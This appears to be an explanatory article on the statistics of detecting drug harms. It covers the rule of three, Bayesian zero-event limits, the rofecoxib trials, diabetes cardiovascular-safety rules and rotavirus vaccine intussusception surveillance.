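Prasad and Makary had also listed animal models, mechanistic science and evidence from ordinary medical practice. In the draft, evidence about mechanism is mainly an option for cases that merit flexibility, such as rare and deadly diseases without good treatments. Researchers must understand the disease well, and the drug must act directly on its main cause, for instance by correcting a single defective gene. (The FDA has separately proposed rules for approving some individualized genetic therapies based on a plausible mechanism.) Data on how patients fare without treatment can also help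 by confirming that the control arm did about as badly as expected.

The draft also links the strength of the statistical evidence required to how well researchers understand the drug. If they don't understand the disease or the drug's mechanism well, the drug is less likely to work, so a single trial at the usual 0.025 level may not protect enough against a false positive. The FDA may then demand a stricter level.

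The one-trial default is still not settled policy. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* points out that the draft treats approval on one trial as routine but does not explicitly endorse the default. Prasad left the agency in April 2026 and Makary in May. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, then told a member of Congress that two of their other journal articles were not official guidance or policy, according to BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking*.

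In late August, the FDA's website still listed the guidance as a draft, "not for implementation", and no final version seems to have appeared by the start of December. By then Diamantas was also leaving. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that Brenner will replace him.

### What a second trial does for rare harms

Suppose a company plans two pivotal trials, each giving the drug to 1,000 people, and the FDA lets it drop one. Dropping the trial greatly weakens protection against a false claim of benefit, but even both trials together would have missed most rare harms.

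| | One trial, 1,000 people on the drug | Two trials, 2,000 people on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a useless drug passes by luck | 1 in 40 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Chance of at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 86% |
| Same, for a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 18% |
| Same, for a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 2% |

A second trial divides the chance of a false positive by 40, because both trials would have to give a positive result by chance. But doubling the number of patients at most doubles the chance of seeing a case of a rare harm. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people, the company would need to give the drug to about 30,000 people, 15 times as many as in the two trials together. Even then, one case might not be enough to show that the drug caused the harm.

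A second trial can still protect patients from rare harms indirectly, by keeping useless drugs off the market so that patients don't face their risks without any benefit.

Companies may also need to test a drug in more patients to show that it is safe enough than to show that it works. The FDA warns in its draft that a trial can be large enough to show benefit but too small or too short to show adequate safety. The company may then need a larger, longer or additional trial. For example, if 150 people took a drug for long-term use in a trial that showed it relieves arthritis pain, at least 850 more people would need to take it to reach the E1 minimum of 1,000.

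## Setting an upper limit on a harm that has not been seen

Suppose a company gives its drug to 1,000 people, and none of them develops liver failure. By the rule of three, the upper 95% limit on the rate of liver failure is about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of people who took the drug. In this example, the limit is about 3 in 1,000.

The rule is most useful for harms that almost nobody suffers without the drug, because a large trial will usually have some cases of a harm that has other common causes.

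### Where the three comes from

If a drug harms a share *p* of the people who take it, each person has a probability of 1 − *p* of escaping the harm. If the people are independent, the probability that all *n* of them escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 1,000 people, this is about 37% for a harm that affects 1 in 1,000, but only 0.004% for one that affects 1 in 100. The upper confidence limit lies between these rates, at the point where the probability falls to 5%:

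(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Solving for *p* gives the exact limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

To get the simpler version, take natural logarithms of both sides of the first equation:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 2.996, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

| People, none harmed | Exact 95% limit | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
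| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,500 | 0.1995% | 0.2% |

The approximation is cautious because it is always slightly too high. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for more than 30 patients, but even with 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact limit of 14%.

Researchers need a special rule when a study finds no cases because the usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't work. It calculates the standard error from the rate in the sample, so a rate of zero gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0 to 0. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) therefore recommends calculating limits directly from the binomial distribution, as above, when a study has few cases or none.

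### Other confidence levels and small numbers of cases

The 3 in the rule is −ln 0.05, so it changes with the confidence level. At 99% confidence the limit is about 4.6/*n*, and at 99.9% it is about 6.9/*n*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* suggests that being able to choose the level may matter in small early studies. In a pilot study of 20 people in which no cases occur, the exact limit is 14% at 95% confidence and 21% at 99%.

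When there are no cases, statistical software often gives 3.7/*n* as the upper end of a 95% interval. This two-sided interval allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end. The rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end, because the lower end is zero and can't be too high. Both limits are correct, but readers comparing two studies should check that both used the same one.

If a trial has cases, the limit is about 4.7/*n* after one case, 6.3/*n* after two and 7.8/*n* after three. In a trial of 3,000 people, the limit is 1 in 1,000 with no cases, about 1 in 630 with one, 1 in 480 with two and 1 in 390 with three. The limits for no cases and one case are not very far apart, although a single case can make a drug seem much more dangerous.

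The limit also applies to one harm at a time. Suppose a drug causes 200 different harms, each in 1 in 1,000 people. In a trial of 3,000 people, about ten of these harms will not appear. Someone who picks out those ten afterwards and applies the rule to each will be too optimistic about all of them. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) argues for procedures that allow for this selection. A simple one divides the 5% risk of error among the 200 harms, which raises the limit for each unseen harm to about 8.3/*n*, or 1 in 360.

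### How many people a study needs

Researchers can also use the rule to plan a study. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm with rate *p*, they need about 3/*p* people. For the same chance of seeing at least two cases they need 4.7/*p*, and for at least three, 6.3/*p*. If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 people, they need 63,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases, about twice as many as for one.

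The table shows which rates of harm a trial with no cases can rule out, and how many people a drug could still harm if a million took it.

| People who took the drug, none harmed | Upper 95% limit on the harm rate | Cases still possible among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300 |
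| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 30 |

If no one in a trial suffers a particular harm, researchers need ten times as many people to make the upper limit on its rate ten times lower. Going from 100 people to 1,000 takes 900 more people and lowers the limit by 27,000 cases per million, whereas going from 10,000 to 100,000 takes 90,000 more and lowers it by only 270 per million.

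To show that a harm is rarer than some limit, a company also needs the true rate to be well below that limit. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100 takes 299 people in a row without a case. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a drug with a true rate of 1 in 200 would pass this test only about 22% of the time, even though it meets the standard. For an 80% chance of passing, the true rate would have to be about one thirteenth of the limit. The test is much better at stopping drugs that don't meet the standard. If the limit is 1 in 200 and the true rate is 1 in 100, the drug will pass only about once in 400 attempts.

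The number of people in a study often depends on how many researchers can recruit. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller. The researchers thought they could recruit 1,250 patients within two years, and calculated that if none had a liver problem, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 liver problems in such patients, so they had little hope of seeing none and added a comparison group.

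### Adding what is already known

The rule of three uses only the trial's results. A Bayesian calculation starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes how likely each possible rate seemed before the trial, and updates it with those results. For rates, statisticians often use the beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which represents roughly what one would know after seeing *a* cases among *a* + *b* people. If *n* more people take the drug without a case, the distribution becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*).

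If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the trial, the prior is Beta(1, 1), and there is a 95% probability that the rate is below about 3/(*n* + 1). This is almost the same as the rule of three. With a prior of Beta(1, *b*), the limit is about 3/(*n* + *b*), so the prior has about the same effect as adding *b* unharmed people to the trial.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that hardly anyone believes the "equally likely" prior, which gives even odds that a drug harms more than half of the people who take it. Other priors that statisticians regard as neutral give different limits. One common choice, Beta(0.5, 0.5), lowers the limit to about 1.9/*n*, and more extreme choices bring it arbitrarily close to zero. In most problems the data would soon outweigh the choice of prior, but when no cases have been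 observed, the limit still depends heavily on it.

Winkler and colleagues' main example is a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see on X-rays. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had this reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, 12 times the old agent's rate. Winkler and colleagues instead suppose doctors expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and were 95% sure it was less than five times as risky. With that prior, the limit is 0.11%.

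This is a large improvement, but much of it comes from the shape of the prior. The distribution they fit to these two judgements, Beta(0.042, 27.96), also gives about even odds that the reaction affects fewer than one patient in 500 million. It is hard to see how doctors could know that about a new agent. A prior with the same average but a less extreme shape, Beta(1, 666), gives a limit of 0.36%. With either prior, 1.8% seems too pessimistic, but the data don't justify concluding that the new agent is safer than the old one. Even if it were exactly as risky, there would have been a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients.

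A prior is easier to defend when it comes from actual patients. If 2,000 people had already received the new agent at the same dose in another kind of scan, and none had reacted, researchers could add them to the 167 and get a limit of 0.14%. They would only have to assume that the two groups were equally vulnerable.

Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious upper limit can lead people to underestimate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Her suspected disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000. Taking the upper limit of 3 in 13,000 as the false-positive rate gives about a 2% chance that she had the disorder. Using the average rate from a Bayesian calculation, 1 in 14,000, gives about 5%. The upper limit made a false alarm look more likely,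 and so made the baby's condition look less worrying than it was.

An upper limit is therefore a poor best estimate of the risk. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5*n*) as the best estimate, which is less than a seventh of the upper limit. In one of their examples, 1 in 100 sepsis cases nationally ends in an avoidable death, and a hospital that has changed its procedures sees no such deaths among 50 sepsis patients. Their formula gives a risk of 0.8%, and they take this to suggest that the change reduced the risk. But a hospital with the national rate would have a 61% chance of seeing none in 50 patients, so the evidence for an improvement is very weak.

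### From medical journals to drug labels

In 1975 the statistician C. L. Rümke wrote to the *New England Journal of Medicine* about what doctors can conclude from the statement that "no side effects were observed". In 1981 Louis published a short article in a statistics journal on the confidence limit. Two years later, Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule of three to doctors in a *JAMA* article called "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" The formula also applies outside medicine. One of their examples was an airline that had never had a fatal accident, and the same arithmetic applies to independent tests of an AI model.

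Eypasch and colleagues revived the rule in 1995 because surgeons who had taken up keyhole surgery were claiming that their operations had no deaths or even no complications. They applied it to well-known reports of keyhole appendix and gall bladder removal, none of which mentioned a major blood vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, which implies that the smallest report covered only about 25 patients. That is too few to rule out a rate of 12 in 100, though the true rate may be much lower.

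The rule later became part of European drug labelling. A 2009 guideline from the European Commission tells companies to sort adverse reactions by frequency:

- very common: at least 1 in 10
- common: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10
- uncommon: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100
- rare: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000
- very rare: less than 1 in 10,000

After a drug is approved, doctors sometimes report a reaction that never occurred in the trials. Companies should not estimate the reaction's frequency from the number of reports, but they can use the upper limit from the trials. If 3,600 people took the drug in suitable studies without having the reaction, the upper limit on its frequency is 1 in 1,200, and the label should list the reaction as "rare".

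This can make a reaction look far more common than it is. Duijnhoven and colleagues found a median of 1,708 people for standard medicines. With that many people, the limit for an unseen reaction would be about 1 in 570, so the label would list it as "uncommon" even if it affected only one user in a million. To list it as "very rare", the company would need more than 30,000 people in its studies. Legemiddelverket's *Veiledning*, guidance from Norway's medicines agency, warns that small trials can produce disproportionately high frequencies. It asks companies to consider whether to state a frequency at all in such cases, and to explain how they arrived at any figure they give. The category "not known" gives patients less information but is probably less misleading when the trials were small.

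### Common misuses

The simplest mistake is to treat zero cases as zero risk, as the surgeons did. The European guideline does not allow labels to claim that a drug does not cause a specific adverse reaction, or describe it as "well tolerated".

Other mistakes come from using the wrong *n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report with no events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they studied for how long. Suppose a company reports that none of the 3,000 people in its trials had a particular liver injury, and claims a limit of 1 in 1,000. Several facts about the trials could weaken that claim:

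- The company counted the controls. If 1,000 of the 3,000 took a dummy pill, only 2,000 people could have shown a harm from the drug, and the limit is 1 in 667.
- It pooled different doses. If 800 of those 2,000 took half the dose that the regulator approved, they may have been at much lower risk. The limit for the approved dose is then 3 in 1,200, or 1 in 400. (People who took more than the approved dose can reasonably count, as long as a higher dose never makes the harm less likely.)
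- It counted people who took the drug too briefly. If the injury develops only after six months of treatment, and 300 of the 1,200 took the drug for that long, the limit is 1 in 100.
- It assumed that the researchers would recognize every case. If only a blood test can reveal the injury, and 200 of the 300 had one, the limit is 1 in 67.

The true limit is 15 times the limit the company claimed, although nobody in the trials had a known injury. The European guideline guards against most of these errors by telling companies to use data from people who took the recommended dose for the recommended time, and to count only studies that could have detected the reaction. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) adds that a trial may have no cases because its admission rules excluded the people most at risk. If so, even a correctly calculated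 limit may be too low for the patients who later take the drug.

Unrecognized harms are the hardest to correct for, because researchers seldom know what share of cases they would miss. If they would recognize a share *s* of cases, the limit becomes 3/(*s* × *n*), so missing three quarters of cases quadruples it. *Adverse drug effects and the controlled clinical trial* argues that a trial can examine only harms that somebody anticipated. This seems too strong, since a patient whose skin blisters will probably tell a doctor even if nobody expected it. The claim is more accurate for harms that resemble ordinary illness. If a drug caused a few heart attacks in elderly patients, their doctors might record every one and still not suspect the drug.

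## Detecting a harm that also occurs without the drug

People have heart attacks whether or not they take a new drug, so researchers can't learn much just by counting heart attacks among those who took it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 patients would have one during a trial anyway, and the drug causes another 1 per 1,000. By the rule of three, giving the drug to 3,000 people gives a 95% chance of at least one heart attack caused by the drug. But on average these people will have six heart attacks, three from the drug and three that would have happened anyway. If the drug were harmless, 3,000 people would still have six or more about 8% of the time.

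Six cases would be weak evidence against the drug even if researchers knew the background rate exactly. They rarely do, because people who join trials differ from other patients, so a trial needs a control arm.

### How many people the comparison needs

The formula for the size of a trial of benefit also works for harms. If a drug doubles the rate of a harm from 1 to 2 per 1,000, a trial with 80% power needs 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001², or about 23,500 people per arm and 47,000 in total.

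With 23,500 people in each arm, researchers would expect about 47 cases with the drug and 23.5 without it. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between these counts by about 8.4, the square root of their sum. The expected difference of 23.5 is 2.8 times as large, which is just enough for a trial to detect the harm 80% of the time.

| Rate without the drug | Rate with the drug | People needed in each arm |
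|---|---|---|
| 10 per 1,000 | 20 per 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 1 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 per 10,000 | 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 10 per 1,000 | 11 per 1,000 | 163,000 |

If a harm is ten times rarer, a trial has to be ten times larger to detect that a drug doubles its rate. In each of the three examples of doubling, the researchers would expect about 70 cases in total. They need more people for rarer harms only to get enough cases.

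The last row shows that when a drug adds 1 case per 1,000, the harm is much harder to detect if 10 per 1,000 would have occurred anyway, because chance variation in the background cases hides the extra ones.

### Rofecoxib and the VIGOR trial

Older painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding, so Merck developed rofecoxib (Vioxx), which mainly blocks COX-2. It went on sale in 1999.

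*Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, reports the VIGOR trial, which tested whether rofecoxib, a new drug, was easier on the stomach than naproxen. The researchers randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or to rofecoxib at twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, and followed them for a median of nine months. Serious complications such as major bleeding occurred in 37 patients on naproxen and 16 on rofecoxib.

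They also reported that heart attacks were less common with naproxen, at 0.1% of patients against 0.4%. The journal's editors later published the counts behind these percentages in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005). The data submitted to the journal included 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, but left out three more on rofecoxib. At least two of the researchers had known about them for more than four months before the article appeared. The full count was 20 against 4. Compared with naproxen, rofecoxib prevented 21 serious stomach complications but came with 16 more heart attacks.

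The patients in the two arms spent almost exactly the same total time in the trial, so if the drugs had been equally risky, each of the 24 heart attacks would have been equally likely to occur in either arm. A split of 20 to 4 or worse, in either direction, would then happen by chance in about one in 650 such trials. Luck was an unlikely explanation but not a negligible one, because Bombardier and colleagues had planned no separate analysis of heart attacks and could have noticed a difference in many other harms.

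VIGOR had no placebo arm, so it could not show which drug accounted for the difference in heart attacks. Naproxen might have prevented heart attacks, because it stops blood platelets from clumping, as aspirin does. Rofecoxib might also have caused them by blocking COX-2, which helps the body make prostacyclin, a substance that keeps clots from forming. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) reports that the prevailing message was that naproxen protected the heart and rofecoxib did not harm it.

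In VIGOR, the risk of a heart attack was 5 times as high with rofecoxib as with naproxen (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 20). Naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to account for the whole difference. In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) combined 11 observational studies and estimated that naproxen prevents about 14%, which would make rofecoxib look about 1.2 times as risky as naproxen even if rofecoxib were harmless. Naproxen's protection therefore probably explained only a small part of the difference.

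### The placebo-controlled trial

The APPROVe trial settled the matter, although it was designed mainly to test whether rofecoxib prevents bowel polyps, which can become cancerous. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports the results for 1,287 people assigned to an ordinary dose of rofecoxib and 1,299 assigned to a placebo, for a planned three years. Blood clots caused serious events, mostly heart attacks and strokes, in 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo. Adjusted for time in the trial, the rate of these events was 1.92 times as high with rofecoxib as with the placebo (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

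APPROVe was less than a third the size of VIGOR, but its 2,600 participants had 72 events, close to the 70 that a trial needs to detect a doubling of risk. There were that many because these events are common at the participants' age and the researchers followed people for years.

The two arms had similar numbers of events in the first 18 months, 22 on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo, and Merck suggested that the risk arose only with longer use. But the confidence interval for those months ran from a 36% decrease in risk to more than a doubling. Patient Care reports that Merck later said it had used the wrong statistical test to support its claim of a late risk. The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), added follow-up after people had stopped taking the tablets. It found no substantial change in the relative risk over time, and the data were consistent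 with an increase that began early.

### Why a common harm can hurt more people

A harm with a relative risk of 1.92 can affect more people than a harm that never occurs without the drug, for which the relative risk is infinite. In APPROVe, rofecoxib added about 7 events for every 1,000 people who took it for a year. At the same risk, a million people taking it for a year would have about 7,200 extra heart attacks, strokes and other clots. The imaginary drug that kills 1 in 10,000 would kill 100 of them.

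More than 80 million people took rofecoxib. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) multiply that figure by APPROVe's excess of 16 events per 1,000 people and suggest that the drug may have caused 1.3 million heart attacks and strokes. This estimate is probably far too high, because people in APPROVe took the drug for more than two years on average, while many ordinary patients took it much more briefly.

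Estimates for the United States are lower but also uncertain. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 100,000 heart attacks and 10,000 deaths. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate of up to 120,000 cardiovascular events, of which 40,000 to 60,000 were fatal. The trials can't resolve this disagreement about deaths. In APPROVe, ten people died in each arm.

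Even a toll this large is hard for doctors to notice, because a heart attack in a 70-year-old with arthritis doesn't need a special explanation. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British medical records to compare how often patients were taking rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with how often the same patients were taking it at earlier times. They could detect the increase in the first two years of sales, but they knew which harm to look for, which makes the task much easier.

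### Ruling out a stated increase

A trial can show that any increase in heart attacks from a drug is smaller than some limit, but not that there is no increase. The FDA formally required diabetes drugs to meet such a limit after Nissen and Wolski (2007) pooled trials of rosiglitazone, a drug that lowers blood sugar, and reported that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%.

Under guidance from December 2008, companies had to compare the rate of major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease, with and without a new drug. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to bring it below 1.3.

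The number of events this takes follows from the standard error. Statisticians work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, because a doubling and a halving are then equally far from no effect. If the drug is harmless and the arms are equal in size, about half of the *D* events will occur in each arm, and the standard error of the logarithm is roughly

√(2/*D* + 2/*D*) = 2/√*D*

The upper end of the interval lies 1.96 standard errors above the result. To have a 90% chance that it falls below a limit *m*, the company needs room for another 1.28 standard errors of bad luck:

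ln *m* = (1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√*D*

Solving for *D* gives about 42/(ln *m*)², which is 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for a limit of 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 611 events require about 30,000 patient-years, such as 10,000 patients followed for three years. Companies therefore tended to recruit patients who already had heart disease or were at high risk of it.

A drug can pass such a test even if it does some harm. With 122 events, a company could observe a 25% increase and still have an upper limit below 1.8. With 611, it could observe a 10% increase and stay below 1.3. If the background rate is 2% a year, a ratio just under 1.3 would add almost 6 events per 1,000 patients a year, nearly as many as rofecoxib added in APPROVe.

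Most of the large trials that followed ruled out a ratio of 1.3. In SAVOR-TIMI 53, which enrolled 16,492 patients, the ratio for saxagliptin was 1.00, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.12. However, the main endpoint did not include hospitalization for heart failure, which occurred in 3.5% of patients on saxagliptin and 2.8% of those on placebo. The companies had run these trials to rule out a harm, but they found that some of the other drugs protected the heart, a benefit that doctors now value as much as the effect on blood sugar. In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, empagliflozin lowered the rate of major events by 14% and deaths from cardiovascular causes by 38%.

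In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the guidance and proposed that companies no longer have to exclude a fixed ratio for every new drug. They would instead need a larger safety database, with at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug. If the control arm were equally large and 2% of patients had an event each year, the trials would produce about 160 events, enough to exclude a ratio of 1.8 but far too few to exclude 1.3.

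### Testing many harms at once

The diabetes trials had one main harm to test. In most trials, researchers record hundreds of kinds of adverse event, and testing them all produces false alarms.

Dividing the 5% risk of error among the tests prevents most false alarms, but it also makes real harms harder to detect. With 200 tests, each harm needs a p-value below 0.00025. In the trial with 23,500 people per arm, the chance of detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 per 1,000 would fall from 80% to about 19%. Restoring it to 80% would require about 61,000 people per arm. The excess of heart attacks in VIGOR had a p-value of about 0.0015, so researchers who applied this correction would have attributed it to chance.

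Researchers do better to name a few serious harms in advance and test for those properly, as the makers of rotavirus vaccines did with a bowel obstruction in infants. They can then treat any other difference as a lead to check in new data. This is roughly what happened with rofecoxib. VIGOR raised the suspicion, and in APPROVe independent committees judged each possible heart attack or stroke by criteria set in advance, without knowing which tablets the patient took.

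Few published trials handle the problem well. Phillips, Hazell and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 184 drug trials from four leading medical journals. In 47% of the trials, researchers tested whether the number of people with adverse events differed between arms, but in only three of the 184 did they correct for the number of tests. Only five trials had specific rules for stopping because of harm.

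### When "no significant difference" means very little

Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A larger p-value means that luck could plausibly explain the difference, but in a small trial even a large harm can produce a p-value above 0.05. The median trial that Phillips and colleagues reviewed had 556 participants. With 278 in each arm, researchers would detect a doubling in the rate of a harm from 1% to 2% only about 16% of the time.

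One example is a trial of clopidogrel, a drug that prevents clots. Adverse events affected 16.7% of patients on the drug and 21.8% on the placebo, and the researchers concluded that "no significant increase in adverse events was observed". The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 17 percentage points lower on the drug to almost 7 points higher. With 171 patients, the trial had only a 13% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one observed, so the lack of a significant increase gave no reassurance that the drug was safe.

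Bombardier and colleagues made a similar mistake about VIGOR. They reported that the difference in heart attacks was not significant among patients who had no medical need for aspirin, which made the danger seem confined to the 4% who did need it. In the corrected data, the patients who didn't need aspirin had 12 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two drugs, 0.91 to 12.78, barely includes 1 (no difference) and also includes a twelvefold increase.

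Reporting the confidence interval would prevent much of this confusion. A reader who sees that a trial has ruled out only a thirteenfold or larger increase is unlikely to conclude that the drug is safe.

### Pooling trials

If no single trial has enough cases, researchers can combine several in a *meta-analysis*. Jüni and colleagues did this for 18 trials of rofecoxib in patients with arthritis or back pain. Patients in these trials had 64 heart attacks in total, and the combined relative risk was 2.24, with an interval from 1.24 to 4.02. The researchers also added the trials in the order in which their data became available, and found that the increase was already statistically significant by the end of 2000. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

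Adding up the cases from all the trials can mislead, because trials differ in their background rates and in how they divide patients between the arms. Across the rosiglitazone trials that Nissen and Wolski pooled, 86 of about 15,560 patients on the drug had a heart attack (0.55%), as did 72 of about 12,280 controls (0.59%). These totals make the drug look slightly protective. But one long trial, which accounted for many of the heart attacks, had twice as many controls as rosiglitazone patients, and this inflated the control total. Nissen and Wolski instead compared the arms within each trial, then averaged the results, and found a 43% increase.

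Rare events make this averaging fragile. If one arm of a trial has no cases, the ratio is zero or infinite, so Jüni and colleagues, like many researchers, added half a case to each arm. If two arms of equal size have one case and none, the ratio becomes 1.5/0.5, or 3, but adding a different small number would give a different ratio.

Trials with no cases in either arm are even harder to analyse. Leaving them out discards data on patients who were not harmed, but adding half a case to each arm can create a spurious effect. If 400 people took the drug and 200 did not, half a case in each arm makes the drug seem to halve the risk. When Diamond, Bax and Kaul (2007) reanalysed the rosiglitazone trials with methods that kept such trials in, some of their estimates of the increase in risk were lower and no longer statistically significant. The drug may well have been harmful, but a conclusion that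 depends on how statisticians treat trials with no cases is not firm.

The choice of endpoint also affects whether a trial detects a harm. In the rofecoxib trials, the pooled relative risk was about 1.0 for strokes and 2.24 for heart attacks, so it was only 1.55 for a broader endpoint that combined both with cardiovascular deaths. Merck's researchers used a similar broad endpoint when they pooled 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients, and found no significant increase over placebo or over painkillers other than naproxen. Jüni and colleagues suspect that the broad endpoint diluted the harm.

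Their own case against rofecoxib was also weak when the drug was compared only with placebo. The relative risk of a heart attack was then 1.04, with an interval from 0.34 to 3.12. They argued that the kind of control made little difference, because the relative risks did not differ significantly between placebo, naproxen and other painkillers (p = 0.41). With so few heart attacks, that test could easily have missed a real difference. The pooled trials gave good reason to suspect rofecoxib by the end of 2000, but it took the 72 events in APPROVe to show the harm against a placebo.

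## Sizing a trial to rule out one named harm: rotavirus vaccines

Rotavirus infects almost every child and is the most common cause of severe diarrhoea in the very young. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) that the virus put 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killed about 20. Worldwide it killed about 600,000 a year, mostly in poor countries. RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine licensed in the United States, caused a bowel obstruction called intussusception in about 1 infant in 10,000. The makers of the next two vaccines each ran a trial of more than 60,000 infants, largely to check for that one harm.

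In intussusception, one part of the bowel slides into the next, like the sections of a telescope. The fold can squeeze the blood vessels until part of the bowel dies. *Intussusception, Infection, and Immunization* (Kombo, Gerber and colleagues, 2001) reports that doctors who catch it within a day can push the bowel back with an enema in about three quarters of cases. Other infants need surgery.

About 50 in every 100,000 American infants have an intussusception in their first year, usually for no known reason. The rate differs a lot between countries. Kombo and colleagues give 12 or 13 per 100,000 for Lima, while *Overview of the Development, Impacts, and Challenges of Live-Attenuated Oral Rotavirus Vaccines* gives more than 300 for Vietnam and South Korea. Differences in how well hospitals detect the condition may explain some of that gap.

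### Five cases against one

RotaShield was a live vaccine that Wyeth made from a monkey rotavirus carrying human rotavirus genes. In the trials of RotaShield and closely related vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had an intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 on placebo. The rate was 2.3 times as high with the vaccines, but six cases are far too few to tell harm from chance. If the vaccines were harmless, the vaccinated group would still have had at least five of the six cases about 39% of the time, because it was larger. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.26 to more than 100.

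CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine for the Prevention of Rotavirus Gastroenteritis Among Children* (1999) notes that only two of the five infants had received RotaShield itself. The agency's advisory committee on vaccines judged the link "temporal rather than causal". Natural rotavirus infection also did not seem to cause intussusception, so there was no strong reason to expect a weakened virus to cause it.

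However, three of the five cases had come within about a week of a dose, and the committee asked for surveillance after licensing. This was a sensible response to weak evidence. If RotaShield causes one extra case per 10,000 infants, a trial that gives it to 10,000 infants will have one extra case on average, and will often have none.

### The reports of 1999

The FDA licensed RotaShield in August 1998, and the committee recommended it for all infants at two, four and six months of age. By 7 July 1999, the national system that collects reports of possible vaccine injuries had received 15 reports of intussusception. Twelve of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

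This sounds damning, but Wyeth estimated that infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June. At the background rate, the number of cases in the week after a dose should have been about

1,500,000 × 7/365 × 51/100,000 = 14.7

So chance alone could explain the reports if doctors had reported every case, but they hadn't. Peter and Myers (2002), in *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines*, cite a later estimate that the system received reports of 47% of cases. If that share applied here, the 12 reports represented about 25 cases.

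The CDC looked at two other sources. Among infants in a California health plan, the rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times as high as in unvaccinated infants, but this estimate was based on a single case, and the interval was 0.7 to 50. Data from Minnesota gave a similar rate. None of the three sources was conclusive, but their results were consistent, and in July the CDC recommended postponing vaccination. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a short wait would do American infants little harm.

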